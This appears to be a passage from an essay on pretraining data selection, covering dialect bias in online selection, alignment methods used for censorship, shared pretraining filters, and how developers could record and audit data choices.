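Online selection with a usefulness score would avoid the biased labels but could still exclude the same writers. A proxy set of pages that resemble exam questions will contain little dialect or informal speech, so such writing may score low even when it is friendly and well informed. Because the program compares texts within each buffer, it could almost always reject texts in a dialect that makes up 1% of the pool. A developer could check for this with little effort by counting dialect features and mentions of different groups in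 the chosen and rejected texts.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

The side effects so far have been accidental, but Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, worry about deliberate ones. They argue that methods for aligning AI systems can be used to promote whatever values the person in charge chooses, so better safeguards are also better tools for censorship and manipulation. They define clear misuse as violating internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or benefiting a few powerful people at the expense of users.

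In their comparison of methods, filtering pretraining data takes the most money and expertise but has the deepest effect. A user may get round a system prompt that forbids a model to discuss an event. If the event was missing from the training data, the model can't describe it unless someone supplies the facts or trains it further.

According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" material from training data and build lists of forbidden keywords, while the Communist Party's main newspaper has been preparing a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship of the public web can also affect models whose developers did not intend to censor them. Some Western models withhold information when users write in Simplified Chinese, which researchers attribute to the censored text available in that script.

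The paper considers the objection that governments don't need these methods because they can simply ban a model. A ban is visible, though, whereas users of a filtered model may not realise that anything is missing. A second objection is that courts and laws protect free expression in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that this protection depends on enforcement, and that American law might even protect a company that slants its own model. They want alignment research to continue, since poorly aligned models can cause serious harm too, and call for more transparency, independent tests for suppressed information, and competition between models.

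The results on dangerous knowledge suggest another limit on the threat of censorship by filtering. Models regained much of the filtered knowledge when given the missing text in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Someone with the model's weights and the missing text could undo censorship just as easily. Censorship would work much better against ordinary users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers.

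Online selection would make censorship harder to notice. A developer might subtract a second score to keep a model from learning abuse, and a censor could do the same using articles that criticise a government. Anyone who inspected the corpus would still find those articles, even though the model had rarely or never learned from them.

The target set therefore needs as much scrutiny as the corpus. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), which concerns selection for fine-tuning, warns that a biased or toxic target can lead a program to select texts with the same faults. It recommends documenting where the target texts came from and auditing the selected texts before the full training run. In pretraining with online selection, the program selects texts during the run, so the audit can't be finished beforehand.

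### What developers could share

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, proposes that developers share some pretraining filters. Its main examples are filters for child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons. Even competitors have a reason to cooperate, because no developer gains from such text in a corpus and a filter is easy to share.

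This is a strong argument for material that almost everyone agrees to exclude. It is weaker for hateful or sexual text, because people disagree about what to exclude, and a mistake in a shared filter would affect many models. For example, every developer who trains on C4 inherits the exclusions made with the Shutterstock list. Publishing a shared filter would at least let outsiders test it on different dialects and groups, and on languages other than English.

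The Singapore Consensus also describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, which helps explain why so many comparisons rely on one run per method. Sharing the results of such experiments could save more money than sharing the filters, which are cheap to run by comparison.

Developers can't share the output of online selection in the same way, because a text's score depends on the model that is learning from it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that a ranking of documents can't be reused after the run that produced it. They argue that researchers should instead identify which properties the valuable documents have in common and test those properties on new data. For instance, if a program kept choosing pages that explain each step of a calculation, a developer could build an ordinary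 filter for such pages, and others could inspect it.

Matlin and colleagues add that these criteria should be compared with less compute-intensive selection methods at the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the criteria. This test is demanding, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that a static quality filter did about as well as OPUS in one of its main settings.

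### Why the corpus no longer documents the training

A developer who fixes the data in advance can say exactly what a model will learn from. Before training Beam, Reflection AI used a separate program to arrange the text into sequences of about 16,000 tokens, put them in their final order and record which document each part came from. The training program did not sample or shuffle the data, so the team could check the sources, proportions and order before using any expensive chips.

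*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that outsiders can replay. A random seed and a list of the documents determine the stream of text, regardless of how many machines are used. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers record the sources of their data, their filtering policies, the versions of each dataset and the settings needed to reproduce a run.

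With online selection, those records no longer show what the model learned from, because the choice at each step also depends on the model's current parameters, the texts in the buffer, the proxy texts drawn for that step and any random draws. In OPUS, it also depends on the optimizer's state. *DAiSy* (2026) uses a small selector that changes during training. The selector estimates how useful each document is, and the language model returns exact scores for the documents it trains on, so an auditor might need the selector's state as well.

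The simplest solution is to record every choice, which would take very little storage. The GPT-2 XL runs with OPUS each used about 4.9 million sequences. At eight bytes per sequence number, the record for one run would take 39 megabytes. For a run as large as Beam's, it would take about 12 gigabytes. Including an equal number of rejected sequences would roughly double that, but it would also show what the model was kept from learning.

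The record should also include the order of the training texts. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that a text's effect depends on when it appears in training. Text that helps a model learn the word "dog" early on may later make it worse at telling a poodle from a terrier. Wang (2024) found in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that texts from the early and late stages of training had the greatest influence on the final model.

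To check that the program followed its stated rule, an auditor would have to recalculate the scores from saved copies of the model, because a record of the choices doesn't prove it. Repeating the whole run might not give the same choices, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they divide the work differently. These differences alter the model a little in any training run, but in online selection they can also change which of two texts with nearly equal scores is chosen, and that choice affects all the later ones.

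It is also harder to determine how any one text affected the model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies systems whose current state affects the data they receive next. Its examples are reinforcement learning, some post-training and simple problems of choosing between uncertain rewards. They do not include the selection of pretraining data, but the difficulty is similar.

An auditor who wants to know what would have happened without a certain page on fractions could repeat the run without it and keep all the later texts the same. The model might then end up worse at arithmetic. But in a real run without that page, the program might have chosen another page on fractions to fill the gap, and the final model would have been just as good.

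Rege proves that the result of the second calculation can't, in general, be derived from the first, however detailed the first calculation's results are. In one simple case, the two results have opposite signs, so an example that seems harmful by one calculation is helpful by the other. Rege also proves, but only for a simple model, that the gap shrinks when the learning rate is small enough, which might make it less serious in pretraining.

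His work also shows that recorded data are enough when the learner affects its future data only through a known selection rule and every relevant choice had some chance of occurring. Online selection could come close to meeting these conditions if the developer kept the complete buffers and published the rule. Random draws, as in OPUS, would satisfy the second condition better than always taking the highest score, as GREATS does.

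Outsiders usually have none of these records. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model trained on particular documents, using only the probabilities the model gives to their tokens. In principle, such a test could help check a developer's claim that a program rejected certain pages.

However, selection could distort the test's results. If the program preferred pages that the model predicted badly, the model would have given the chosen pages lower probability than the rejected ones even before training on them. To allow for that difference, an auditor would need the developer to disclose the selection rule.
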